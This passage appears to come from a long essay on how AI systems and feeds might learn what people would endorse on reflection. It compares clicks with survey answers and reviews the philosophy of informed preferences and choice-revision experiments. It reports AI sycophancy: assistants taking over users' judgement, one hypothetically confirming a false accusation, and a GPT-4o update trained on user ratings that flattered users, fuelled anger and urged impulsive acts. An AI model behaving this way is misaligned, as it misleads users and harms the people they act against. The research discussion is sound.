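| Beliefs | Above average | Above average |
| Value judgements | Above average | Below average |
| Actions | Above average | Below average |

Users liked conversations that could lead them to hand over a judgement or an action, but not those in which they seemed to have done so and been harmed. This comparison cannot show that people generally regret following such advice, because the signs of harm often included regret itself, such as a user writing "it wasn't me" about a message the assistant had drafted. Conversations in which users complain will naturally get low ratings. Users who were pleased with a drafted message they sent would seldom have counted as harmed, and many who regretted sending one would never have come back to say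 so.

The high ratings in the middle column are also hard to interpret. People who rate conversations are not typical users, and nobody knows how they would have rated a more cautious answer. Some may have been grateful for comfort in a crisis. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the ratings might reflect a robust wish to defer to the assistant, which some people could endorse.

### Why satisfied believers matter

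Users who adopted false beliefs were the exception. They stayed satisfied even when they seemed to have acted on those beliefs, for example by confronting people or ending relationships. Most continued to express the beliefs and voiced no regret.

Suppose a man asks an assistant whether his sister is stealing from their mother. The assistant says she certainly is, and he stops speaking to her. He gives the conversation a thumbs-up. A month later he still uses the assistant, and if a researcher asks, he says it helped him see the truth. His behaviour, his first rating and his later opinion all suggest that the assistant served him well. If his sister took nothing, all three are misleading, and he would reject the assistant's answer as soon as he learned the truth.

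Collecting ratings later, once people have seen the consequences, is a sensible remedy. It works when someone regrets a message by the evening, but it works for a false belief only if the person discovers that the belief is false. Suppose 60 of 100 users approve of a careful answer, while 80 of 100 approve of one that confirms a false suspicion. If a tenth of those 80 learn the truth within a month and change their minds, 72 still approve. The careful answer has more approval only if more than a quarter learn the truth and change their minds, and a man who has stopped speaking to his sister because of the suspicion is less likely to learn it.

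A learner cannot take lasting satisfaction as proof that a person endorses a preference, because the person would also have to keep that preference after getting accurate information. Somebody has to check the facts, and the person's satisfaction ratings will not show when a check is needed.

Ratings matter more when developers train on them. Sharma and colleagues tested a reward model that developers had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts designed to lead an assistant to take over a user's judgement, generated 32 answers to each, and selected the answers the reward model scored highest. These were about as likely to take over the user's judgement as answers chosen at random. The reward model's scores did not show the preference for such answers that users' ratings might suggest, but selecting by those scores did not make such answers less common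 either.

### An update that users liked

OpenAI went further in April 2025 and trained an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, directly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the updated model flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company finished releasing the update on 25 April and started to withdraw it three days later.

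The training combined several changes, including the new reward based on users' ratings. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users or flatter them when criticism would help more. It says that users' ratings can favour agreeable answers and probably amplified the problem, but its account describes no experiment that isolates the effect of the ratings.

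OpenAI had also tested the update on a small number of users before releasing it, looking at their ratings, their choices between pairs of answers, and how much they used the model. The results seemed positive. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company released the update because of the user results, and later called this "the wrong call".

Comparing revealed and stated preferences might not have prevented the mistake, because both favoured the update. The testers noticed something because they were judging the model against OpenAI's written principles for its behaviour. Using those principles as the standard is a normative assumption, and it was useful in this case. Users' feedback still had some value, because it was among the signals OpenAI monitored in the two days after release, before deciding to withdraw the update.

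In an earlier account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help with flattery that people tire of. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) reports a month-long trial in which people at first found an AI that sought a relationship with them more engaging than one that avoided it. Its ratings then fell by 0.17 percentage points per session, while the other's rose by 0.19. At that rate, twenty sessions would change the difference between their ratings by about 7 points. Giving more weight to long-term satisfaction would help much less in a case like that of the man who misjudged his sister.

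Whether people generally prefer sycophantic assistants is less clear than the GPT-4o episode suggests. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) notes that truthfulness is among the traits people most often say they want from AI. But in an experiment reported in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked briefly with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI, and 54.6 per cent chose to continue with the sycophantic one, compared with the roughly one third expected by chance.

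These findings need not conflict. People who picked the sycophantic AI were especially likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely than others to say that it gave the most useful advice. Someone can want truth from an adviser and sympathy from a companion, so a system that learns from people's choices would be wrong to treat their choice of companion as a judgment about which AI gives better advice.

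Annotators' comparisons also show limited bias towards flattery. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three large collections and found that the preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average. But ties were common, and the biggest differences often occurred where agreeing with the user was appropriate.

### Why statements can mislead

People may say what sounds good, as when a reader who enjoys celebrity gossip tells a researcher she wants foreign news because that is the more respectable answer. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) tried to reduce this pressure by asking participants to design an ideal feed for an invented person instead of for themselves. The participants were 20 Americans aged 18 to 24 who said they wanted high-quality news but often engaged with posts from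 unreliable sources. The feeds they designed were more reliable than one built to maximise engagement, and the participants found them more satisfying.

Designing a feed for someone else removes some of the embarrassment, but it may create another bias if people make more responsible choices for others than for themselves, as when parents who eat poorly pack vegetables for their children. The study also cannot show how common the gap is, because Kim and colleagues left out the people who didn't have one.

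Social desirability probably doesn't explain most of what Milli and colleagues found. If their participants had mainly wanted to appear fair-minded, they would have rejected attacks on their opponents as well as on their own side, but the feed built from their answers kept the attacks on opponents.

The wording of a question can affect people's answers as much as the wish to look good. Milli and colleagues asked people whether they wanted "tweets like" one by a named author. A participant might have taken this to mean tweets by the same person, on the same subject or in the same tone. If she likes the author but is tired of the subject, she could correctly answer that she does or doesn't want them. The three possible answers also don't record how much she cares, so a tweet she would hate to miss scores the same as one she would mildly enjoy.

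Answers about hypothetical situations may also be a poor guide to what people would do. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people rated sycophantic answers 9 per cent higher in quality, and their stated likelihood of using the model again was 13 per cent higher. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) asked people whether they wanted the same chatbot for a future task and then gave some of them what they chose. If anything, participants slightly disliked the more sycophantic version. The two studies used different models and tasks, so the real consequences may not explain the difference. But the second result is better evidence of what people would do, because participants who answered carelessly could get a chatbot they did not want.

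Most survey answers don't require people to give anything up. A participant in the Twitter study could say yes to all twenty tweets, but a feed has to rank them, and people only have time to read so many in an evening. People may also exaggerate if they know their answers will change their feeds. A user who wants slightly less politics might say "no" to every political post.

Finally, platforms can never collect enough answers. Kim and colleagues point out that nobody can rate every post they see, and that answers about a few posts are hard to generalise to others. A platform has to predict the missing answers from behaviour, so even a feed based on stated preferences will depend partly on the clicks that those preferences were meant to replace.

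### The case for trusting choices

The weaknesses of stated preferences give defenders of revealed preference a good argument. People have to give up forty minutes to watch a forty-minute documentary, but nothing to say that they want to watch more documentaries. The person choosing also knows things that a survey doesn't record, such as how tired she is tonight. And a platform that overrules how adults spend their own time because of what they once told a researcher gives a great deal of power to whoever wrote the questions.

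Researchers have sometimes mistaken demand for manipulation. Milli and colleagues recount that many people blamed YouTube's recommendations for leading viewers to extreme political channels, but later studies found that viewers often arrived through their own subscriptions or links from other sites.

The point about tiredness seems right, and a system that ignored behaviour would serve people badly on many ordinary evenings. The argument that choices are better evidence than statements because people give something up to make them is weaker for feeds. Lingering on a post takes a few seconds and hardly any decision, so it may take less effort than answering a survey question about it. Typing an angry reply takes more effort than clicking "like", yet in Epstein and colleagues' data replies fit people's values worse than likes did. People put effort into replying to posts that matter to them,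 but they may not want to see more such posts.

A company that relies on behaviour still has power over users, because it decides how much each behaviour counts. Twitter decided that a predicted reply should count up to 27 times as much as a predicted like. That decision affected what people saw at least as much as the wording of a survey would have, and users had less chance to notice it. A defender of revealed preference could reasonably reply that Twitter should have counted follows and reposts instead, but the company would still have had to judge which choices express what people want, and it could not determine that from the choices alone.

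### What the gap leaves open

Sometimes what people choose and what they say they want are both worth having. *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* reports an experiment in which some people received recommendations that matched what they actually wanted, and others received recommendations that matched what they wished they wanted. People were more likely to choose the first kind and enjoyed them more. But they felt that the second kind made better use of their time, and they were more willing to pay for a service that provided it and to use that service again. Someone who thought carefully about her evenings might want mostly enjoyment, mostly time well spent, or a different balance at weekends.

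When there is a mistake, the gap does not show where it lies. Let e be the value a person would put on angry political posts after informed reflection. Suppose a learner's estimate from her clicks is e + a and its estimate from her answers is e + b, where a and b are errors. Then

answers − clicks = (e + b) − (e + a) = b − a

Say her clicks imply a value of 1 and her answers a value of −1, so the gap is −2. Each of these explanations fits:

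| Error in clicks (a) | Error in answers (b) | Endorsed value (e) | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | −1 | The feed provokes her and her answers are accurate |
| 0 | −2 | 1 | She enjoys the posts but won't admit it |
| 1 | −1 | 0 | Both are partly wrong |
| 3 | 1 | −2 | She would reject the posts more firmly than she says |

Collecting more clicks and survey answers would make the estimate of the gap more precise, but would not show which row is correct. A gap of zero also proves little, because it appears whenever the two errors are equal, as they are for the man who was wrong about his sister.

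Many platforms already combine engagement with survey answers. If a platform weights them equally here, its estimate is 0, which is correct only if the errors cancel out. Any other weighting assumes that one source is more accurate, and the platform needs a reason for that assumption. Milli and colleagues report that, according to experts from seven platforms, including survey answers can make users more likely to stay. This is good for the business, but staying on a platform is itself a revealed preference, so it is not independent evidence that the mixture is closer to what users would endorse.

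Researchers could learn more by changing something that should affect only one of the errors. If the woman's answers move from −1 to 0 when the survey becomes anonymous, part of the gap probably came from her wish to look good. If her clicks on angry posts drop sharply once the feed stops putting them at the top, their position probably caused some of the clicks. Such experiments can reduce particular errors, but a and b are errors only relative to e, whose value depends on what counts as informed reflection.

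## What it means to endorse a preference on reflection

Philosophers and economists disagree about what it means to endorse a preference, and their definitions can give opposite verdicts on the same person.

Two cases show where the definitions differ: a saver who has never left the pension plan her company put her in, and a reader who spends most evenings clicking on posts that make him angry.

### Three accounts of endorsement

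The philosopher Richard Brandt proposed testing a desire by confronting it, repeatedly and vividly, with the relevant facts. He considered a desire rational if it survives. If the saver still wants to be in the plan after dwelling on its fees, her debts and her likely income at 70, her preference passes the test.

Peter Railton, another philosopher, asked what a fully informed version of a person would want for the actual person. A fully informed saver would never forget a bill or overspend, so she might prefer to take the cash and invest it herself. But she would also know that her actual self would soon spend it, and might want her actual self to stay in the plan. Fumagalli (2025) notes in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare* that even leading critics of informed-self accounts see this focus on the actual person as an improvement.

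Harry Frankfurt explained endorsement in terms of what people want to want. Someone who takes a drug but wishes they could stop acting on the craving has a desire they do not endorse. The same is true of a reader who wishes that angry posts did not appeal to him.

Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein wrote that nudges should make people better off "as judged by themselves". *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves* (Sunstein, 2017) gives the example of Edna, a professor who thinks joining her university's pension plan would be a terrific idea but never gets round to it. The university starts enrolling staff automatically, and she is very glad. Sunstein compares such nudges to a satnav, which may find a better route than the driver would but leaves her to choose the destination.

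All three accounts approve of Edna's enrolment, assuming the plan suits her. They differ on less tidy cases:

| Person | What an informed self would want for them | What they want to want | Their own judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edna | Stay in | Stay in | Better off in |
| A saver who is proud of saving but overlooks a card debt at 25 per cent interest | Leave and pay off the debt | Stay in | Better off in |
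| A reader who clicks angry posts but wishes they did not appeal to him | Probably fewer posts | Fewer posts | Better off with fewer |
| A reader whom the posts make miserable, but who thinks a good citizen should be angry | Depends on what counts | Keep the posts | Worse off with them |

The reader in the last row endorses his anger in Frankfurt's sense but judges that it makes his life worse. His informed self could endorse or reject the anger, depending on whether it considers everything he cares about or only what is good for him. As Sobel notes in *Subjectivism and Idealization* (2009), theories that define a person's good by informed desires usually exclude some of those desires, which lets the theories account for people who knowingly sacrifice themselves.

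The reader's clicks may also express no preference worth endorsing or rejecting. Heathwood (2019), in *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being*, distinguishes wanting something in the behavioural sense, which is only a disposition to pursue it, from being genuinely attracted to it. A man can keep prodding a sore tooth without finding anything attractive about the pain. If the reader clicks on angry posts in the same way, a learner that assigns those posts a positive reward is wrongly treating his habit as evidence that he likes them.

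### Whether there is one informed self

Informed-self accounts assume that information would lead a person to one answer. In 1994, before he defended idealisation, Sobel argued that it might not. The informed self would have to experience different lives to know what they are like, and Gwern's *Against utilitarianism*, which summarises Sobel's paper, describes two ways it could do so. The self could live the lives one after another and remember them all, but then each life would affect how the next one felt. A year without news feels different to someone who has just spent ten years reading angry posts than to someone who has never read one. Or the self could forget each life before starting another. It would then have several verdicts, which might conflict, and would need some rule for combining them.

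Connie Rosati's objection, as explained in Norlin's (1995) review, concerns choices that change the chooser. Someone deciding between a life of sympathetic attention to others and one of determined insensitivity is deciding which feelings to develop and which to stifle, whereas eating liquorice ice cream leaves a person's tastes unchanged. An adviser who could fully appreciate both lives would have to be so changeable that they had no settled character from which to prefer either. Rosati also doubts that the adviser would have any authority. A woman without empathy may care no more about what an empathetic version of herself wants for her than someone who hates chocolate cares about the orders of an imaginary chocolate lover.

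The way people represent the facts also poses a problem. Velleman (1988), in *Brandt's Definition of Good*, argued that people can represent the same facts vividly in more than one way, with different effects on what they want. A chart of the saver's balance at 67 and a photograph of an unheated flat might convey the same information about her retirement but move her by different amounts.

In *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith (2021) imagines a novel that regularly turns its readers into egoists, although it contains no falsehoods or errors of logic. An altruist who learns that it would convert her too would call the effect brainwashing before reading it, but afterwards would say that she had seen something true about life. Being fully informed seems to require reading the book, yet what her informed self wants depends on whether that self has read it.

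The best reply is to require less information. Norlin points out that Rosati's arguments apply only if the informed self knows everything about the options, not if it knows as much as the actual person could. Fumagalli defends a theory of this less demanding kind, which relies on the preferences people can form from accurate information and careful judgement, and lets the amount of information vary with the choice. The saver needs to know about fees, her employer's contributions, her debts and her probable income, but she does not need to have lived as both a comfortable pensioner and a poor one.

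A defender can also accept that some questions have no answer. One commenter on Gwern's summary suggests that if some well-informed selves recommend one life and others another, the two lives may simply be incomparable, just as some people are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald. Suppose that 95 of 100 reasonable ways of informing the saver lead her to stay in the plan, while 55 of 100 ways of informing the reader lead him to want fewer angry posts. Her preference is then fairly secure because it depends little on which informed self counts as hers, while his depends heavily on which one counts as his.

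The reply works better for the pension saver than for the feed reader. A pension plan changes her bank balance more than her character, but years in a feed can change what a reader finds important. That makes his choice more like the case of Rosati's two lives. The reply also depends on a judgment about how much information is enough. Fumagalli quotes critics who call complete information "inescapably normative", and the same is true of adequate information, because somebody has to decide what counts as adequate.

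### Why correct a person's desires at all

If things are good for people because people want them, it is odd to correct what people want before counting it. David Enoch made this objection in 2005 with an analogy that Sobel recounts. Changing a watch's battery makes it a better guide to the time because the time does not depend on the watch. If the time were whatever the watch showed, every reading would be right and nobody would have a reason to repair it. Likewise, informing the saver makes sense if there is already a fact about what is good for her, but then that fact is the standard and her preferences are only a guide to it.

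Enoch's opponents could count people's actual desires instead of their informed ones, but this gives clearly wrong answers. In one of Sobel's examples, a woman desperately wants to marry her high school sweetheart, not knowing that they would be miserable together. Informed desires give a better answer, but Enoch argues that the reason for using them comes from the theory his opponents reject.

Sobel replies with the example of a careful test of which ice cream a person likes best. The tester makes sure that the person is equally hungry for each flavour, has her cleanse her palate between spoonfuls and varies the order. These precautions ensure that she reacts to the ice cream and not to the taste of her toothpaste, without assuming that there is a correct favourite to find. In the same way, information gives a person an accurate idea of what an option would be like, so that the desire she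 forms is about that option. Sobel adds that anyone trying to rig the result would be unlikely to choose a fully informed self as the judge, because it is so hard to know what such a self would want.

Enoch concedes that theories can justify idealising if they openly revise the ordinary idea of value, and Sobel points out that many supporters of idealising theories offered them as such revisions. *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook* is a later reply to Sobel.

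Sobel's reply is convincing for factual errors. A saver who misreads a fund's fee has not formed a preference about the fund she is buying. But accounts of reflection often add other conditions, such as Arneson's calm mood, and the ice cream test gives these less support. Carlsmith asks why a calm state should count for more than an emotional one. Suppose every post the reader sees is true. He wants fewer of them when he is calm but more when he is angry, and when angry he says that anger is the proper response to what they report. More facts would not show in which mood he understands the posts better, so a rule that counts only his calm preferences assumes the answer.

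### Whether there is a rational agent underneath

Economists who study biases often treat departures from rational choice as mistakes, then try to work out what people would have chosen if they had reasoned correctly. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, argue that this method implicitly divides each person into an inner agent with consistent preferences and a set of psychological quirks that interfere with it. Kleinberg and colleagues' model of a feed similarly divides the user into a thoughtful system 2 and an impulsive system 1. Infante and colleagues object that economists assume the inner agent is rational without giving any psychological explanation of how it thinks.

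If there is no such agent, removing a person's biases may leave no definite preference. A saver who contributes 6 per cent only because that was the default might have no view of her own on whether 6 per cent is better than 7.

Sometimes a person's choices contain no bias to remove. Sunstein describes Gretchen, who knows that her cafeteria meals are fattening and likes them a lot. Her employer moves the salads and fruit to the front, and she starts choosing those and likes them a lot too. She makes no mistake in either case, so correcting for errors cannot show which lunch she really prefers.

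Sunstein answers that most cases are not like this. In his example, Luke, who has heart disease, wants to take his medicine but forgets, and is glad of his doctor's text messages. We can see that forgetting was a mistake by Luke's own standards without a theory of inner agents. Sugden had also conjectured that few people would admit to problems of self-control. When Sunstein asked about 200 people online, 70 per cent agreed that they had one. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because 55 of the 70 percentage points came from people who only "somewhat" agreed, and the question began with the statement that many people believe they have such a problem.

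*The Econ within or the Econ above* offers a more theoretical defence. It separates procedural rationality, which concerns how people reason, from structural rationality, which concerns whether their attitudes fit together. An observer can ask which preference would fit the saver's other beliefs and wants without assuming that some part of her has already worked it out. If she dreads depending on her children and regrets every year she saved nothing, staying in the plan fits those attitudes.

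But there is often more than one way to make attitudes fit. Suppose the reader prefers the feed to a novel, a novel to an early night, and an early night to the feed. Reversing any one of these preferences produces a consistent ranking:

| Preference reversed | Resulting order |
|---|---|
| Early night over feed | Feed, novel, early night |
| Feed over novel | Novel, early night, feed |
| Novel over early night | Early night, feed, novel |

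Each ranking keeps two of his three preferences and puts a different option first. He has to change one of the preferences to be consistent, but consistency does not determine which one.

Hausman (2022), in *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges*, rejects purified preferences as the standard for nudges because behavioural economists have themselves found that people lack a stable ranking of their options. Hausman seems right to reject any general method for uncovering a hidden ranking. But people can still make mistakes by their own standards, as Luke does when he forgets his pills.

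### Approval that the nudge produces

In another of Sunstein's examples, Mary's default is a cheap health plan with limited cover, and she prefers it to the alternatives. If her default were instead an expensive plan with fuller cover, she would prefer that one. In either case, an official could cite her approval to justify the default, even though the default produced it.

Sunstein accepts that her judgement cannot settle which plan she should have. It can still rule out a third plan she would dislike. To choose between the two she would approve of, he suggests examining her welfare directly or finding out what informed people usually pick when they have to choose actively.

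The problem is harder when a decision changes what someone values, as having a child may. In *As Judged by Themselves* (2025), Paul and Sunstein argue that people's own judgement gives no unique answer in these cases, since people might be happy either way. They propose that measures of welfare may provide an answer, but acknowledge serious doubts about whether the goods in such different lives can be compared.

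The 2025 paper follows a 2019 paper by the same authors, which critics interpret in different ways. Fabian and Dold (2022), in *Agentic preferences*, take the 2019 paper to argue that a nudge is acceptable if people assent to it afterwards. Pettigrew (2023), in *Nudging for changing selves*, takes it as a warning that later assent can mislead when the nudge led to an experience that changed the person's values. The 2025 paper is closer to Pettigrew's reading.

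Fabian and Dold's criticism matters whichever reading is correct, because officials and companies cite later approval. They discuss a proposal to use smaller plates in cafeterias, on the grounds that large plates create an illusion that makes people take too much food. Its supporters argued that customers were just as satisfied with small plates. But plate size may also suggest how much it is proper to eat, so the small plates could have introduced a bias instead of removing one, and equal satisfaction is consistent with either explanation.

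They would rely instead on "agentic" preferences, which people form by trying things and noticing how they feel about the results. Someone who hopes to be an astronaut may keep skipping the gym but love her course in astrochemistry. If skipping the gym depresses her, perhaps she still wants to go into space and should take up swimming. If it doesn't, a research job on the ground may suit her better. The advantage of such preferences is that the person has tested them in her own life, as Mary has not had to do with her opinion of her health plan. But feelings also depend on the environment. A reader whose friends all use the same feed may feel competent and well liked after every furious reply, and so pass the test only because of those surroundings.

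Pettigrew's alternative combines the values that a person holds at different times. Suppose being in the plan is worth −4 to the saver by the values she started with and 6 by the values that five years of saving will give her, while staying out is worth 0 by both. With equal weights, enrolment scores

(−4 + 6)/2 = 1

and the company should enrol her. If her original values get more than 60 per cent of the weight, the total falls below zero and it should not. This is more explicit than trusting whichever version of her happens to be answering, but the verdict depends on the weights, and her earlier and later selves may disagree about those too.

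People can also regret whichever option they choose. Bykvist's *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* considers a man who will prefer being single if he marries and being married if he stays single. Mary, by contrast, would approve of either plan. In both cases, the preference used to judge the choice depends on which option was chosen.

Approval is still some evidence of endorsement if people might have disapproved. Suppose 90 per cent of automatically enrolled employees say they are glad to be in the plan. If 90 per cent of employees at a similar firm without automatic enrolment are glad to be out, people are probably just approving of what they have. If only 40 per cent of them are glad to be out, the enrolled group's approval is stronger evidence of endorsement. A survey of enrolled employees alone could not distinguish these cases, because 90 per cent would approve in both.

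### Whether preferences are the right target

The accounts so far disagree about which preferences count. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that developers should not treat preferences as the basic thing for AI to satisfy. People construct their preferences from reasons and values, but a reward function records only the resulting preferences. The reader may want to avoid certain posts because they are cruel, a word that both describes the posts and condemns them. A learner that records only a reward of −1 cannot predict whether he would also object to a post that was angry but fair. A theory of consistent choice doesn't help decide which preferences an AI should serve either, since a person can pursue vicious aims with perfect consistency.

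Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would still let AI systems learn rewards for narrow tasks in which people are willing to trade off their values. For other tasks, they want a system to meet standards that suit its social role, such as those of a good assistant, and everyone with a stake in the system to negotiate and agree on those standards. A pension assistant, for example, might have to explain fees plainly and never treat silence as consent to a worse plan. A news feed might have to stop using provocation to keep people reading. Neither rule requires anyone to work out what the saver or the reader would want after ideal reflection.

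But developers have to learn the standards from people, who also form their ideas of good conduct in steered environments. Someone who has used engagement-ranked feeds for fifteen years may think it normal for a feed to provoke its readers. The negotiation also needs an agenda, a first draft and a list of options, which can steer people in the same way as a frame, a default and a menu. The ideal of a good assistant may also lead back to the original difficulty of knowing what people would endorse, because a good assistant presumably helps them get it.

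The proposal still has an advantage over learning from clicks, because people who argue about a rule have to give reasons that others, including people who have never used the feed, can challenge. OpenAI's testers had grounds for concern about the flattering GPT-4o update in the company's written principles, but not in users' ratings and choices. Such standards seem most useful for ruling out ways of treating people. A feed that is banned from provoking readers would still have to learn something about their preferences to choose between showing them local politics and football.

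### Where the accounts meet and where they don't

Most accounts would accept four minimum conditions for an endorsed preference, though some need a little stretching:

1. The person is not mistaken about a fact that would change the preference.
2. The preference lasts beyond the mood or moment in which it arose.
3. The person's own concerns supply the standard, not an outsider's idea of a good life.
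4. The reflection could have led the person to reject the preference.

Frankfurt's account does not mention facts, so a supporter would have to add the first condition. The saver with the card debt fails it. A reader who wants angry posts at midnight and regrets it every morning fails the second. Mary's approval of her health plan fails the fourth if she would have approved of any plan she was given. The last condition also excludes a case that worries Carlsmith, in which brainwashing convinces its victim that it revealed the truth.

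Accounts of endorsement would still differ even if everyone accepted these conditions. Suppose the saver studies every fact she can absorb and still wants to stay in the plan, but a version of her with unlimited knowledge would tell her to leave. Her wish to stay passes Thaler and Sunstein's test, which relies on the judgement she can actually make, but fails a full-information account. Frankfurt gives authority to what the reader wants to want, but Carlsmith asks why one desire should overrule another just because it is about desires. When a choice changes a person's values, someone also has to decide how much weight to give the earlier and later values, and more information about the options can't settle that.

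The accounts also disagree about whether people always have a preference to discover. An informed-self theorist can say that Mary prefers one of the health plans and would discover which one by learning more. Infante and colleagues' criticism suggests that she may have no such preference. On Carlsmith's view, no hypothetical version of Mary can settle the matter unless she chooses to give it that authority, so at some point she has to decide for herself what to care about.

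## Letting people reconsider their choices

Philosophers usually imagine a better-informed version of a person reflecting on her choices, but experimenters can ask the actual person to do some of that reflection by showing her which of her choices conflict and letting her change them.

### Choosing a rule and then breaking it

Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, tried this with 110 people, mostly students at Ohio State University. For each of six rules of consistent choice, participants first decided whether to let the rule make a choice for them or to choose for themselves. One rule was that removing an option you did not choose should not change your choice. Another was that if you pick A over B and B over C, you should pick A over C (transitivity).

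They then chose among gambles for small sums. In one example, black offers a 20 per cent chance of $10, grey a 40 per cent chance of $6, and white a 20 per cent chance of $7. White is clearly worse than black, so it may work as a decoy. Someone who chooses black when all three are offered, but grey when white is removed, breaks the first rule. Participants who had selected that rule earlier saw it on one screen with both of their choices. They could change either choice, drop the rule, or leave everything as it was. A random draw determined which decision counted for payment, so careless answers could cost them money.

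About 85 per cent of the time, participants selected the six rules as ones they wanted to follow. Those who selected a rule were no more likely to follow it. They broke it in 30 per cent of the relevant choices, while others broke it in 24 per cent, which is not a significant difference.

People may revise their choices only because they think the experimenter wants them to look consistent. To measure this pressure, Nielsen and Rehbeck also offered the opposite of each rule, such as "if you pick A over B and B over C, pick C over A". Participants selected these opposite rules about 10 per cent of the time, and got the same chance to resolve any conflicts with their choices.

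| What participants did | Conflicts with the six rules (468) | Conflicts with their opposites (124) |
|---|---|---|
| Changed their gambles to fit the rule | 47% | 20% |
| Dropped the rule | 13% | 35% |
| Left the conflict alone | 37% | 33% |
| Something else | 3% | 11% |

When participants settled a conflict with one of the six rules, they kept the rule and changed their gambles 79 per cent of the time, compared with 36 per cent for the opposite rules. This difference is good evidence that many were correcting mistakes. But they changed their gambles to suit a nonsensical rule in a fifth of conflicts, so some of the 47 per cent may reflect compliance or confusion.

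The difference also disappeared in an online version with 500 people, which tested only a rule called independence and its opposite. Independence requires that someone who prefers one gamble to another still prefers it after the experimenter mixes the same third gamble into both. Participants changed their gambles in 31 per cent of conflicts with independence and 31 per cent of conflicts with its opposite.

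Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the laboratory data one rule at a time and found that participants reliably favoured the real rule over its opposite for only two of the six, transitivity and the rule about removing options. They then tested the second of these on 451 new people online. On average, participants who had selected the rule and broken it corrected 21 per cent of their violations, compared with 7 per cent for its opposite. The effect is therefore real for this rule, but much smaller than in the laboratory, where the figures were 71 and 17 per cent. Of the new participants, 51 per cent selected the opposite rule, which suggests that many people will agree to almost any rule a researcher presents.

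Bayle and colleagues suggest that people may not see that they have broken the more complicated rules, even when a screen explains it. If so, a person's leaving a choice unrevised is weak evidence that she endorses it. She may not have followed the explanation, or she may be tired.

### When people break a rule on purpose

Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, suspected that the original experiment made the rules look too attractive. Almost any rule seems sensible beside its opposite, and the gambles gave people no visible reason to break one. They dropped the opposite rules, called the real ones "choice assistants", and let participants review all their choices under each rule together, whether or not these conflicted. They also used gambles like these, in which one random draw determines what both would pay:

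| Chance | 18% | 20% | 42% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First gamble | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
| Second gamble | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |

Both gambles offer a 20 per cent chance of €30, but the first offers a 42 per cent chance of €9 and the second a 38 per cent chance. One of the rules therefore requires everyone to take the first. But someone who takes it has a 20 per cent chance of getting nothing and seeing that the other gamble would have paid €30. A person who hates regret might choose the second gamble and stand by that choice.

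Herweg and colleagues tested 237 people on four rules, which gave 948 cases. They counted a violation as a mistake if the participant corrected it and ended up selecting the rule, and as intentional if the participant kept breaking the rule and ended up rejecting it. About a quarter of all cases met one of these definitions, and 70 per cent of those were intentional. Intentional violations clearly outnumbered mistakes even for transitivity, although participants in Nielsen and Rehbeck's laboratory had changed their gambles in 66 per cent of conflicts with that rule.

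The two experiments differ in their gambles, wording, participants and way of counting, so we can't tell which difference mattered most. But a learner would reach nearly opposite conclusions depending on which experiment it used as evidence of endorsement.

### Whether revisions last

If people revise only to satisfy the experimenter, their new choices may not agree with what they choose a few weeks later. Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020) checked this in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*. They asked 596 Cornell students to make hypothetical investments for retirement, and 237 of them repeated the task two to four weeks later. The same investments appeared in several forms, such as a gamble that leads to a second gamble and a single gamble with the same overall chances.

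When a participant's choices differed between two forms, the researchers showed her both and asked whether it made sense to choose differently. They did the same for some pairs of choices that already agreed. The returning participants revised 46.0 per cent of the conflicting pairs towards consistency, but changed only 1.9 per cent of the pairs that agreed. This suggests that people didn't change their answers just because someone asked about them. They may still have wanted to look consistent, though, since they could see which pairs conflicted.

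Over both sessions, inconsistencies between forms fell from 22.4 to 8.4 per cent of the possible number. But one kind began and ended at about 14 per cent of its possible number. In these cases, participants chose differently between later investments depending on whether they had first turned down a safe one. They may have done so deliberately.

On average, participants revised their choices slightly towards riskier investments. Using a statistical model, Benjamin and colleagues attribute this shift to fewer errors, with no clear change in how much risk people wanted. They estimate that most participants had a fairly high tolerance for risk, so their earlier errors tended to make them look more cautious than they were.

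Agreement between the two sessions improved much less than consistency within them. Among people who saw the same sums of money both times, 72.5 per cent of first choices matched across sessions, and 77.7 per cent of revised choices did. Suppose a person has a settled preference between two investments, and each session's choice matches it with probability p, independently of the other. The two sessions then agree with probability

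p² + (1 − p)²

An agreement rate of 72.5 per cent gives p ≈ 0.84, and 77.7 per cent gives p ≈ 0.87. On this simple model, revision brought people only slightly closer to a lasting preference. Much of the new consistency came from people making their choices consistent within a session, and the answer they settled on sometimes differed between sessions.

Participants attributed 45.7 per cent of their revisions to an initial mistake. For another 38.4 per cent, they chose the explanation "Answering all of these questions made me change what I want". Benjamin and colleagues take this to mean that thinking helped people to understand their preferences. It could also mean that the questions created the preference, as other questions seem to do.

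### From a rule to a way of life

If someone revises a choice, repeats the revised choice weeks later and can explain the error, a learner has good reason to discard the original. But consistency rules don't determine which choice to keep, as the example of the feed, the novel and the early night showed.

The students were about 21 and were choosing between incomes they might have after 65. They could agree that their answers should not depend on the form of a diagram without committing themselves to saving more, retiring early or caring about money at all. Likewise, to find out whether a reader endorses spending every evening furious at his feed, someone would have to ask him directly about those evenings.

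### Learning a reward from a conversation

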